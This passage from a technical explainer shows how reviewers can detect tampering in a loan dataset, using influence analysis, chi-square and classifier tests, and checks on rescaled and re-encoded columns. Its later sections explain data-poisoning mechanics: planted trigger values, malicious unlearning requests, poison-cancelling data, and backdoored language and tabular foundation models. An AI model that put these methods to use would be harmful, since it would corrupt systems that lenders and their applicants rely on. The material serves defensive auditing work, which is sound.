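where *T* depends on how unevenly influence is spread among the rows and can never exceed √(*α*(1 − *α*)). For a deletion of 1 per cent, that ceiling is about 0.1. Suppose that a result from 10,000 rows has Δ/*σ* = 0.05. It lies five standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call overwhelming, yet removing 100 well-chosen rows might still reverse it. Collecting more data makes the standard error smaller but leaves Δ/*σ* about the same, so a large table offers no protection against the loss of a fixed percentage of its rows.

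The approximation can miss rows that matter only in combination. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact method for regressions with one coefficient of interest. For a set *S* of deleted rows, the coefficient falls by

Σ(*x*·*r* over the rows in *S*) / Σ(*x*² over the rows that remain),

where *x* is the row's value of the feature, after adjustment for the other features, and *r* is the gap between the row's actual and predicted outcome. Each deletion adds to the top of the fraction and also shrinks the bottom, so the effect of one row depends on which others have gone. Konrad and Kuschnig reanalysed the Mexican trial and six similar ones. In two of the seven, removing a single observation changed the sign of the effect, and 15 removals were enough in every trial.

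Rankings can be just as sensitive to a few deletions. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 2 of its 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In those two votes, the model originally in second place had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, so somebody honestly cleaning out implausible votes might have deleted exactly those two. Changing the top model on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, took many more deletions, 92 out of 3,355 (2.74 per cent).

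The result for the lender's branch is also robust, since making its default rate lower than that of the other branches requires deleting at least 271 of its defaults, or 2.7 per cent of the whole table. But a narrower conclusion, such as the effect of income on repayment among retired applicants, might depend on far fewer rows, so a deletion's size alone doesn't show whether it is safe or suspicious. Sensitivity also shows only what a deletion could do. Konrad and Kuschnig warn that somebody could use their method to choose which records to remove, but they add that an influential set may reflect contamination, a badly chosen model or a real pattern.

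### Malicious requests to forget data

Erasure requests give outsiders some control over which rows are deleted. Deleting a row doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from it. Retraining the model without the row would remove this, but is expensive for large models. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model.

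*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that many tests of unlearning methods delete examples at random or remove a whole class. Some papers have studied requests that come mostly from one group. Real requests are unlikely to be random. A borrower who defaulted has more reason than others to want their record deleted, so even honest requests could slowly lower the default rate in the lender's table.

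Malicious deletion requests can do much more damage. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when someone asks a model to forget images that were never in its training set. The images were genuine training images with small alterations, submitted in batches of 10 to 100. The unlearning methods under attack work partly by adjusting the model until it does badly on the images it is supposed to forget. An attacker with full access to the model could reduce accuracy to as little as 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, where guessing among the ten classes would score 10 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent. An attacker who could only query the model did almost as much damage. The researchers also tried six ways of verifying requests, but none blocked the altered images without also rejecting many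 valid requests.

This attack depends on the model learning from whatever the requester submits. The lender can avoid it by looking up the applicant number, deleting its own stored row and retraining. A request for a row that isn't in the table then deletes nothing. Retraining on 10,000 rows takes little compute, but retraining a very large model may be infeasible.

Looking up the row doesn't help if the attacker planted it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes attackers who contribute both poisoned data and data that cancels the poison's effect. The trained model behaves normally at first. The attackers then ask the owner to forget the cancelling data, and the poison takes effect even though the deletion adds no false values. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers have used the same idea to activate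 backdoors, including in systems where many participants train a model jointly. If one source contributed all the deleted rows, a reviewer should therefore check what else it contributed.

Requests to delete genuine, unaltered records can also do harm. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026), a network security paper, includes among its threats an attacker who asks to have benign examples removed. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) presents an attack that makes a model less useful through requests to forget ordinary-looking data. The attacker cannot alter this data after submitting it.

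Some attackers may want information rather than a damaged model. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain tasks, somebody who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting deletions and observing the results. The attack works even if the owner responds to each request exactly as if it had retrained the model from scratch. Retraining therefore protects the lender against requests to delete rows it never had, but not necessarily against this kind of reconstruction.

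### Checking the stated reason

A reviewer who still has the old version of the table can test a deletion by applying the stated reason to every row in it. The reviewer then looks for deleted rows that the reason doesn't cover and kept rows that it does. If the deletion was honest and complete, there should be neither.

Suppose someone deletes a branch's 300 loan defaults and says they were duplicates. Each deleted row should then match a row that is still in the data. If most don't, the explanation is false. The matching row must still be there because otherwise someone could delete both copies and justify each deletion by pointing to the other. If two rows agree on everything except the outcome, a person who always keeps the one marked "repaid" is changing the data while appearing to tidy it.

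The reason given for a deletion can be true of every deleted row and still be an excuse. Suppose 300 loan records were deleted, all of them defaults at one branch, and the explanation is that they lacked an age. All 300 did lack one, but so do 1,200 rows that are still in the table, and somebody has to explain why the rule was applied only to defaults at that branch. The cause may be innocent, such as a script that crashed after processing the first branch, although a crash would not explain why the script kept repaid loans that lacked an age.

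Both lists can be empty after a malicious deletion. An attacker might first blank out the ages of selected defaulters and then run an ordinary filter for missing values. Only a version from before the blanking would reveal this. Or the attacker might invent a rule that covers the rows they want to remove, such as "remove loans from this branch below a certain income", and apply it consistently. Stating the rule before any rows are deleted makes this second method harder.

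Some reasons for deleting a row aren't recorded in the table. For example, a row doesn't show whether its owner asked for erasure, so the reviewer has to compare the deleted applicant numbers with the log of requests. A perfect match shows that every deletion followed a request, but not that the requests were honest. Deletions of near-duplicates are also hard to check, because two careful people may disagree about whether the rows match.

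### Comparing deleted rows with kept rows

The reviewer can also ignore the stated reason and ask whether the deleted rows differ from the rest. For labels, the usual tool is a chi-square test. It calculates how many rows of each kind one would expect if deletion had nothing to do with the label, and adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

*χ*² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

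With two labels, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The lender's honest deletion of 240 repaid loans and 60 defaults matches the expected numbers exactly, so *χ*² is 0. Deleting 300 defaults gives this instead:

| | Repaid, actual | Repaid, expected | Defaulted, actual | Defaulted, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0 | 240 | 300 | 60 |
| Kept | 8,000 | 7,760 | 1,700 | 1,940 |

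Here *χ*² is about 1,237, far too large to be plausibly due to chance. The table's overall default rate barely changed, but the deleted rows are highly unrepresentative.

A more careful attacker could defeat this version of the test by also deleting 1,200 repaid loans from other branches. The 1,500 deleted rows would then contain exactly 20 per cent defaults, and *χ*² would be 0, even though the branch's default rate would still have fallen to 14.3 per cent. Testing each branch separately catches this, with a *χ*² of about 643 for that branch. But testing many groups produces false alarms: with 50 branches and a 5 per cent threshold, two or three would fail by chance, so the reviewer needs a stricter threshold.

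The test also misses small selective deletions hidden in larger legitimate ones. A deletion of 300 rows would pass with up to 73 defaults, when 60 are expected. Removing those 13 extra defaults would barely change the overall default rate, but in the Mexican trial, 15 deletions were enough to produce a significant result in the opposite direction. When the expected numbers are very small, say below five, the 3.84 threshold is unreliable and the reviewer should use an exact test.

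In very large tables, by contrast, even trivial differences become statistically significant. For a deletion as large as the one in N-BaIoT, a gap of about 0.15 percentage points between the labels of deleted and kept rows would be significant. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but duplicates come in groups. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than whether it passes the threshold.

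Checking one column at a time can miss deletions that depend on a combination of columns. An alternative is to label every row of the old table "deleted" or "kept", train a classifier to predict the label, and test it on rows it hasn't seen. A good measure of its performance is the probability that it gives a random deleted row a higher score than a random kept row, which is 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Accuracy is a worse measure here because a classifier that always answered "kept" would be right 97 per cent of the time. In the branch example, the rule "this branch and defaulted" covers all 300 deleted rows and only 100 of the 9,700 kept ones, which gives a probability of about 0.995.

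The reviewer should leave out the applicant number and any column that the stated reason uses. Otherwise, if rows were deleted for missing ages, the classifier can identify them just by checking whether the age is missing. Even with those columns left out, a high score may have a legitimate cause. Self-employed applicants may be more likely both to leave income blank and to default, and a rule that removes old loans will remove more defaults if the oldest loans date from a recession. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the classifier can't learn much from two deleted rows or detect a difference in something the table doesn't record.

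Finally, the reviewer can train the lender's model with and without the deleted rows, and compare the change with the changes from many random deletions of the same size. This can catch a small deletion with a large effect. For linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give a formal test of whether the most influential set of a given size has more influence than ordinary sampling variation would explain. But the reviewer has to choose which result to measure. Overall accuracy would not reveal the kind of attack that Barash and colleagues demonstrated, because only one applicant's prediction needs to change, and the reviewer is unlikely to know whose.

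## Rescaling a column and re-encoding categories

Deleting duplicates didn't change any of the remaining values in the lender's table, but rescaling income and re-encoding employment type rewrote two whole columns. These two operations account for 19,360 of the 19,400 cells marked "yes" in the change mask. They are normally harmless because they apply the same rule to every applicant. A reviewer can check them with simple arithmetic, which also singles out the other 40 cells.

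### One rule for every row

A change is column-wide if one function *f* produces every new value from the old one:

new value = *f*(old value), with the same *f* for all rows.

For the lender's incomes, *f*(*x*) = *x* / 1,000. For employment type, *f* is a lookup list that turns "salaried" into 0, "self-employed" into 1, "retired" into 2 and "unemployed" into 3.

Chapman and colleagues define a transformation in almost the same way, but they let *f* use the whole column as well as the individual cell. This covers operations such as subtracting the column's mean, which is still a column-wide change because the same number is subtracted from every row.

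The definition is too broad if *f* can be anything. If no two applicants had the same income, a long enough lookup list could produce any new values, including 61.777 for applicant 2977, and every edit would count as column-wide. For a numeric column, the reviewer should therefore accept only short formulas with one or two adjustable constants. A lookup list is acceptable for employment type because each of its four entries must fit hundreds of rows.

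It also matters whether *f* is invertible, meaning that different old values always get different new ones. Dividing by 1,000 is invertible, since multiplying by 1,000 gives the old income back. Rounding to the nearest $10,000 isn't, because $48,200 and $51,900 both become $50,000.

### Why an invertible rule adds no information

Mutual information is a standard measure of how much a feature reveals about the label. For a feature *X* and a label *Y*, it is

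*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ],

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of rows with value *x* and label *y*, *p*(*x*) is the share with value *x*, and *p*(*y*) is the share with label *y*. The sum covers every combination of value and label. If the feature and the label are unrelated, *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

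Now apply an invertible *f* to the feature. The rows that had the value *x* are exactly the rows that now have the value *f*(*x*), so every share in the formula stays the same. Therefore

*I*(*f*(*X*);*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Suppose that the lender's 9,700 rows break down like this:

| Employment type | Code | Rows | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salaried | 0 | 6,000 | 780 | 13% |
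| self-employed | 1 | 1,500 | 450 | 30% |
| retired | 2 | 1,400 | 210 | 15% |
| unemployed | 3 | 800 | 500 | 62.5% |

Employment type then carries 0.074 bits of information about the outcome, roughly a tenth of the 0.722 bits needed to determine it. The codes give the same result as the names because the row counts are the same.

For continuous measurements, the sum becomes an integral. Stretching a variable changes its probability density by some factor, but *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* (2018) shows that this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the result for any continuous one-to-one mapping. This kind of invariance means that the unit of measurement doesn't matter, as *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021) notes about a related measure.

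*f* can't single out an applicant, because its only input is the old value. Two applicants with the same old income get the same new income, whether or not they repaid. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to make a value coincide with a label in chosen rows, and dividing everyone's income by 1,000 can't do that. Mutual information alone doesn't prove that *f* treats individual applicants this way, because it is an average over the whole column. If *f* isn't invertible, mutual information can fall but never rise, because merging values only removes distinctions.

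### Models that react to a change of scale

Equal information doesn't guarantee equal predictions, because some algorithms are sensitive to the size of the numbers.

A decision tree can split the training data the same way after a column is rescaled. The tree sorts applicants with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below 40,000. After dividing income by 1,000, the question becomes whether it is below 40, and the same applicants fall on each side. The same splits are possible after applying any increasing function *f*, because it keeps the applicants in order. A curved function such as a logarithm may still move a threshold slightly within the gap between two training incomes, which could affect a new applicant whose income falls in that gap.

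Changing a column's unit also doesn't change the predictions of ordinary linear regression without a penalty. If the model multiplied income in dollars by a coefficient *β*, the refitted model multiplies income in thousands of dollars by 1,000*β*, and *βx* = (1,000*β*)(*x*/1,000).

Nearest-neighbour models do react. They predict an applicant's outcome from the most similar applicants in the training data, and usually measure similarity as a straight-line distance. Take three invented applicants:

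| Applicant | Income | Age | Distance from A, income in dollars | Distance from A, income in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $48,200 | 30 | – | – |
| B | $48,300 | 65 | 106 | 35 |
| C | $49,200 | 31 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

A's nearest neighbour is B, who is 35 years older, when income is measured in dollars, but it is C when income is measured in thousands of dollars. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) notes that such distances between records are meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a common scale.

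Penalised regression is also sensitive to rescaling. It adds a penalty for large coefficients to the measure of error, which helps keep the model from fitting noise. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, while the lasso penalises their absolute values and often sets some coefficients to zero. Changing a feature's unit changes the size of its coefficient, and therefore the penalty.

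Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive how large this effect is. For ridge regression with uncorrelated features, their equations imply that the average estimate is the true coefficient multiplied by

*nν* / (*nν* + *λs*²),

where *n* is the number of rows, *ν* the variance of the feature in its original unit, *λ* the strength of the penalty, and *s* the number by which somebody divided the feature. Suppose that the lender's incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and that *λ* is 9,700. With income in dollars, the penalty has practically no effect on the coefficient. With income in thousands, it shrinks the coefficient by 0.25 per cent. If the team divides by the standard deviation instead, the coefficient shrinks by half.

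Larsson and Wallin also fitted the lasso to four real datasets, scaling each in two ways. On the triazines dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients under one scaling all had coefficients of zero under the other.

Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, tried 12 scaling methods with 14 kinds of model on 16 datasets. Their results for 13,611 dry beans, which the models had to sort into seven varieties from 16 measurements, show how much the choice of model matters:

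| Model | Accuracy, unscaled | Accuracy, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Support vector machine | 58.0% | 92.6% |
| Neural network | 29.8% | 93.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 92.8% | 92.6% |

Scaling doesn't always help. On a dataset about shellfish, a nearest-neighbours model explained 52 per cent of the variation without scaling and 47 per cent after standardisation. Pinheiro and colleagues used each model's default settings, so careful tuning might change some of these gaps. But legitimate rescaling can raise or lower accuracy substantially, so a jump or drop afterwards is poor evidence of tampering.

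### Checking a rescaled column

Four common methods use these formulas:

| Method | New value |
|---|---|
| Change of unit | *a* × *x* |
| Standardisation | (*x* − mean) / standard deviation |
| Min–max scaling | (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) |
| Robust scaling | (*x* − median) / interquartile range |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. Each rescaling method subtracts one constant from the whole column (zero for a change of unit) and divides by another. A graph of the new values against the old ones is therefore a straight line, and an altered row will usually lie off it.

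If the reviewer doesn't know the constants, the two versions can supply them. For a change of unit, the reviewer divides each new value by the old one and takes the median, the middle value when the ratios are in order:

*a* = median of (new value / old value).

In the lender's table, 9,660 ratios are 0.001 and 40 are not, so the median is 0.001. It would stay at 0.001 as long as fewer than half of the rows had been altered. Altered rows distort the average much more easily. Applicant 2977's ratio is 61.777 / 35,900, or about 0.00172. If the other 39 altered rows had similar ratios, the column's average would be 0.001003. Using that average as the scaling factor would give applicant 1042 an expected income of 48.34 instead of 48.2, and every correctly rescaled row would look slightly wrong.

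Next, the reviewer checks every row against the estimated rule:

| Applicant | Old income | 0.001 × old income | New income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 48,200 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 0 |
| 2977 | 35,900 | 35.9 | 61.777 | 25.877 |
| 6310 | 27,500 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

In the whole table, 9,660 rows fit and 40 don't. The changed cells in those 40 rows are residual cells, meaning that no explained change accounts for them. Whether they point to an attack depends on what the rows have in common and on what else could have caused the misfit, such as capping extreme values or filling gaps.

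The check needs a small tolerance for rounding. The lender recorded incomes in whole dollars, so an income in thousands needs no more than three decimal places, and any gap above 0.0005 is too large to be rounding error. If the team had also rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, the tolerance would have to be $500, and the check would miss many edits smaller than that.

Standardisation and min–max scaling subtract a constant before dividing, so the ratio of new to old values varies from row to row. The reviewer can instead take pairs of rows with different old values and divide the difference between their new values by the difference between their old ones. The median of these slopes gives *a*, and the median of (new value − *a* × old value) gives the constant to add. An altered row spoils every pair that includes it, so this method tolerates alterations in up to about 29 per cent of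 rows instead of 50. In the lender's table, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs would be affected.

Fitting a line is also safer than recalculating the mean and standard deviation. Pinheiro and colleagues calculated the scaling constants from the training rows alone, so that the test rows could not influence training. A reviewer who recalculated them from the whole table would get slightly different constants and might conclude that every value was wrong.

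The scaling constants are worth checking because one row can distort them. Larsson and Wallin warn that min–max scaling is sensitive to outliers. If incomes run from $5,000 to $205,000, min–max scaling turns $48,200 into 0.216. If someone changes one applicant's income to $20,005,000 before scaling, the same $48,200 becomes 0.00216, and almost the whole column is squeezed into the bottom hundredth of the scale. Only the altered row falls off the line relating original values to scaled ones, even though the damage is in all the other rows.

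If the team took logarithms, the reviewer can take logarithms of the old values and fit a line to the result. Some methods have no short formula. Quantile transformation, which Pinheiro and colleagues also tested, assigns new values by each row's rank. The reviewer can at least check that the rows are still in the same order, but an edit that keeps a value between its neighbours will pass this check.

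### Checking re-encoded categories

To check re-encoded categories, the reviewer can cross-tabulate the old names and new codes, counting the data rows that have each combination. If the re-encoding is correct, each name goes with one code and each code with one name, so every row and column of the table has exactly one count above zero.

The lender's new version passes this test. In a variant, 12 self-employed applicants have the code for retired:

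| Old category | Code 0 | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salaried | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| self-employed | 0 | 1,488 | 12 | 0 |
| retired | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| unemployed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |

The *g*₃ error measures how far the table is from following a single rule. It is the smallest share of rows that somebody would have to remove for each old value to have only one new value. To calculate it, keep the largest count for each old category and discard the rest:

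*g*₃ error = 1 − (sum of the largest counts) / (number of rows).

Here this is 1 − (6,000 + 1,488 + 1,400 + 800) / 9,700 = 12 / 9,700, or 0.12 per cent.

Kivinen and Mannila introduced the measure for databases in which the value in one column is supposed to determine the value in another. *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues, 2023) compares it with other measures, but uses *g*₃ for the share of rows kept, so the error is one minus the figure given there. Another measure counts every row that conflicts with at least one other, and would count all 1,500 self-employed applicants, 15.5 per cent of the table, because each applicant's row conflicts with another in the same category. A third counts conflicting pairs and gives 0.04 per cent. The *g*₃ error is easier to act on, because it corresponds to the 12 rows that someone needs to inspect. *Approximate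 Keys and Functional Dependencies in Incomplete Databases With Limited Domains* (2024) describes an earlier comparison that also favoured *g*₃ for counting violating rows, though not for measuring how well one column predicts another.

A program that uses a lookup list gives the same code to the same category every time, so even one exception needs an explanation. An error rate of 0.12 per cent might be unremarkable in a database full of typing mistakes, but not in the output of such a program.

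The reviewer should calculate the error in both directions, from names to codes and from codes to names, because only a one-to-one match gives zero in both. The 12 miscoded rows give an error of 0.12 per cent in each direction. If the team had given salaried and retired applicants the same code, the error from names to codes would be zero, because each name would still have only one code, but the error from codes to names would be 1,400 / 9,700, or 14.4 per cent.

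The calculation assumes that the most common code in each category is the right one. If 800 of the 1,500 self-employed applicants had the same wrong code, it would count those 800 as correct and the other 700 as errors. Comparing the result with a documented list of codes avoids this mistake.

The *g*₃ error is also useless for columns where most values are unique, which is why incomes need a formula. Parciak and colleagues point out that the share of rows kept is always at least the number of distinct old values divided by the number of rows. If the lender's 9,700 rows contained 9,000 different incomes, the error could not exceed 7.2 per cent even if somebody shuffled the entire column. If every income were different, the error would always be zero.

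In a related test, Wan and Han (2026, *Strength Is Not Value*) planted known errors in three real tables of 32,561 to 114,919 rows and tried to find them using rules of the form "this column determines that one". Rules that held more strongly across the table tended to raise fewer false alarms, but they were not reliably better at finding the planted errors. One rule scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of strength but found fewer than 1 per cent of the planted errors. Wan and Han trace much of this to errors located where the rules could not expose them. In a re-encoding, for example, if only one row has a given old value, no other row can contradict its new one.

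### One-hot encoding and merged categories

With one-hot encoding, where each category has its own yes-or-no column, the lender's three applicants look like this:

| Applicant | salaried | self-employed | retired | unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2977 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6310 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four columns together preserve the original information. To check them, the reviewer first confirms that each row contains exactly one 1, then records the name of the column containing it. These names form a single column that the reviewer can cross-tabulate with the original.

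Some teams leave out one of the columns, say "salaried", and represent that category with a row of zeros. A program may also write a row of zeros for an unfamiliar category, such as "student". Students and salaried applicants then look identical in the new version, but a cross-tabulation with the old version shows the difference.

One-hot encoding can drastically change a table's shape. In *SAVeD*, Frenk and Shraga (2025) encoded the *Titanic* passenger list, a standard practice dataset, in two ways. One-hot encoding produced 1,733 columns, while replacing categories with learned embeddings produced 167. They count both results as valid versions of the original.

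Their software learns to recognise such versions, but it would be a poor detector of tampering because they train it to treat some alterations as harmless. These include small random changes to numbers and blanking each cell with a probability of 2 per cent. An edit to 40 incomes affects far fewer cells than this blanking does.

Merging categories is column-wide but not invertible, so it can lose information. How much depends on which categories the team merges. These are the results of combining salaried applicants with each of the other groups:

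| Merged with salaried | Default rate of merged group | Information about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 13% | 0.074 bits |
| retired | 13.4% | 0.074 bits |
| self-employed | 16.4% | 0.057 bits |
| unemployed | 18.8% | 0.008 bits |

Combining salaried and retired applicants loses almost no information, because their default rates are similar, but combining salaried and unemployed applicants loses nearly nine-tenths of the information. A model trained on the result could no longer use employment type to tell a group with a 62.5 per cent default rate from one with 13 per cent, and might approve many more unemployed applicants. An insider could cause this deliberately, and a cross-tabulation of old categories against new ones would show no misfits.

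### When a column-wide change does harm

Even a consistent, invertible change can ruin a model if the rule is wrong, or if nobody applies the same rule to the inputs when the model is in use.

Suppose the lender trains a decision tree on incomes in thousands but forgets to divide new applicants' incomes by 1,000. If the tree approves anyone with an income above 40, it will approve anyone who earns more than $40 a year. Nothing is wrong with the training table, so comparing its versions can't reveal the fault.

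Category codes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the lender's software assigned codes alphabetically, with 0 for retired, 1 for salaried, 2 for self-employed and 3 for unemployed. If somebody later rebuilds the list from a batch with no retired applicants, salaried becomes 0, and the model treats salaried applicants as retired. The team can prevent this by saving the code list and scaling constants with the model. They could also detect the mismatch by sending a few known applicants through the live system and comparing the values that reach the model with those in the training table.

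Units can change before data reaches the lender, as in the NSA's example of miles becoming kilometres. If the lender also buys each applicant's distance from the nearest branch, and the supplier converts every record, every value is multiplied by 1.609. A model trained on the converted data would still work, but the existing model would treat 10 miles as 16.1 miles.

If the supplier converts only new records, the column mixes two units, but the mask shows no change in the old rows. Comparing typical distances in the old and new rows might reveal this, though a difference of a factor of 1.6 could also mean that the lender has started attracting customers from further away. Recording the unit with every delivery is more reliable.

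Reversed codes are harder to notice because even the scale of the numbers looks right. In 2019 the medical journal JAMA retracted a trial report with a reversed conclusion, according to AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019). The trial assigned 240 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, to either a three-month support programme or usual care. The original report found the programme reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits. NEJM Journal Watch had summarised that finding for doctors in November 2018.

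The researchers then discovered a programming error in their analysis. In the corrected results, patients in the programme averaged 1.40 hospitalisations and emergency visits for the disease in six months, against 0.72 for patients in usual care. Swapping the codes for two groups of patients would cause this kind of reversal, because each patient's correct outcome would count towards the wrong group.

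No test in this section would find such a swap, because the old and new codes match one to one. If the lender's team swapped the codes for "repaid" and "defaulted" throughout the table, the *g*₃ error would be zero and the mutual information would stay the same. The model would learn to approve the applicants most likely to default, and its measured accuracy would look normal as long as the test rows had the same swapped codes. The lender's apparent default rate would jump from 20 to 80 per cent, which somebody should notice. In the trial, there was no such jump to notice, because half of the patients were in each group.

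Swapping codes does no harm if everyone who uses the data knows about it, but it does harm when someone reads the new codes with the old meanings. Larsson and Wallin note that exchanging the zeros and ones of a yes-or-no feature would not change most of their results, provided the model includes an intercept, a constant term that can absorb the shift.

Recoding errors can also have milder effects. *Correction* (2025), a notice about a trial of long-term breathing support, reports that a mistake in recoding patients' questionnaire answers affected two tables but none of the conclusions.

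Finally, numeric codes can impose an order that the categories don't have. The lender's codes put retired applicants, at 2, between self-employed applicants at 1 and unemployed applicants at 3. A linear regression that has only this column must predict default rates along a straight line:

| Employment type | Code | Actual default rate | Rate predicted from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| salaried | 0 | 13% | 12.6% |
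| self-employed | 1 | 30% | 23.3% |
| retired | 2 | 15% | 33.9% |
| unemployed | 3 | 62.5% | 44.6% |

The model predicts more than twice the true rate for retired applicants and far too low a rate for unemployed ones. The column still contains all the information, but a straight line can't fit the rates. A decision tree can, because it can isolate code 2 with two splits. One-hot encoding solves the problem for linear regression by giving each category its own coefficient, and the predictions then match the actual rates. It also puts every pair of categories the same distance apart, which matters for nearest-neighbour models.

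## Why a feature changed in only some rows looks suspicious

An attacker who wants to influence particular decisions has a reason to change a feature in only some rows. Setting 40 incomes to 61.777, for example, can favour particular applicants in a way that dividing every income by 1,000 can't. Partial edits therefore deserve more suspicion than column-wide changes.

### The argument from contrast

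The reasoning goes like this:

1. An attacker usually wants the model to treat some cases differently from others.
2. The model can learn to do this only from a signal that some training rows have and others lack.
3. The attacker has good reasons to edit few rows.
4. Targeted tampering with a feature therefore tends to leave a partial edit.

A dishonest borrower needs a model that is wrong about only a few applicants, because the lender would soon notice one that approved everybody. A saboteur may be satisfied with a model that is wrong about everyone, and can get one by scrambling a whole column, but such general damage is easier to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which tested attacks on two standard image collections, found that changing labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7 per cent of the time, yet on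 one of the collections they never lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points.

The need for contrast follows from the formula for mutual information. If every row has the same value, then *p*(*x*) = 1 and *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*), so the total is zero and the column reveals nothing about the label. This table shows how much a model could learn about the outcome from whether an applicant's income is exactly 61.777, depending on which rows have that value:

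| Rows with income 61.777 | Repaid, among these rows | Repaid, among the others | Information about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 repaid rows | 100% | 79.9% | 0.0013 bits |
| All 7,760 repaid rows | 100% | 0% | 0.722 bits |
| All 9,700 rows | 80% | – | 0 bits |

Marking every repaid row would give the strongest possible signal, but it would ruin the attack because the model would learn that anyone without the value defaults, and would reject nearly every real applicant. With only 40 marked rows, the value provides very little information on average, so predictions for ordinary applicants hardly change. But when an applicant declares $61,777, every matching example in the training data is labeled "repaid".

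The attack therefore also depends on the unmarked rows, which teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that of 36 backdoored language models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 almost never showed the backdoor behavior without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 trained on fewer clean examples than poisoned ones.

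Rows can contrast even when every value has changed. For example, an edit could alter every income but treat repaid and defaulted loans differently. No single rule based on the old income would then explain the new values, so the reviewer should look for values that don't fit the rule the others follow, rather than for unchanged values.

Editing only a few rows preserves the model's ordinary behaviour and makes the edits hard to find. A reviewer who read 100 random rows of the lender's new table would have a 34 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 40 altered rows, and about a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least two, the minimum needed to notice a repeated income.

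Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that if poisoning with a trigger works, the poisoned data must still differ from clean data in a way that a statistical test can detect. The guarantee is weak, because the test need only do better than guessing and the proof assumes that the data source was once clean. It also applies to whole datasets, so a reviewer may not be able to pick out the altered cells.

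Targeted tampering tends to produce partial edits, but honest corrections also change only the cells that need correcting, so the argument doesn't show that a partial edit is likely to be tampering. It also doesn't cover attacks that delete genuine rows, add false ones or swap the meaning of a code in every row.

### How few rows an attack needs

A change to a feature in even a few rows can be cause for concern, because experiments on tables show that an attack can succeed with far fewer than thousands of altered rows.

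Some of the lowest numbers come from tabular foundation models. Developers train these models in advance, mostly on artificial tables. To make a prediction, the model takes as input the new row and a set of labelled rows, called the context. An altered row in the context can therefore affect the next prediction without new training.

Nassiri and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on records of network traffic. Each model received 2,000 labelled rows as context and classified 1,000 others as harmless or malicious. The researchers planted a trigger in some of the context rows and labelled those rows harmless, then measured how often malicious traffic with the same trigger passed as harmless. They ran every test five times on each of two datasets.

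With 10 altered rows, or 0.5 per cent of the context, the attack on one dataset succeeded 95.9 per cent of the time against TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 per cent against TabICL. With 40 or more, it always succeeded. Even with 400, both models classified at least 99.8 per cent of ordinary traffic correctly. Wrong labels without a trigger, at a rate of 20 per cent, lowered accuracy to 98.9 per cent for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2 per cent for TabICL, but did not give the attacker reliable control over chosen cases.

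These results may overstate the danger to the lender. The datasets were easy to classify, and one version of the trigger was a value ten standard deviations above the average, which a simple range check would catch. Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional model made of many decision trees, on clean data as a control, so their finding that the attack never worked on it doesn't show that XGBoost can resist poisoning.

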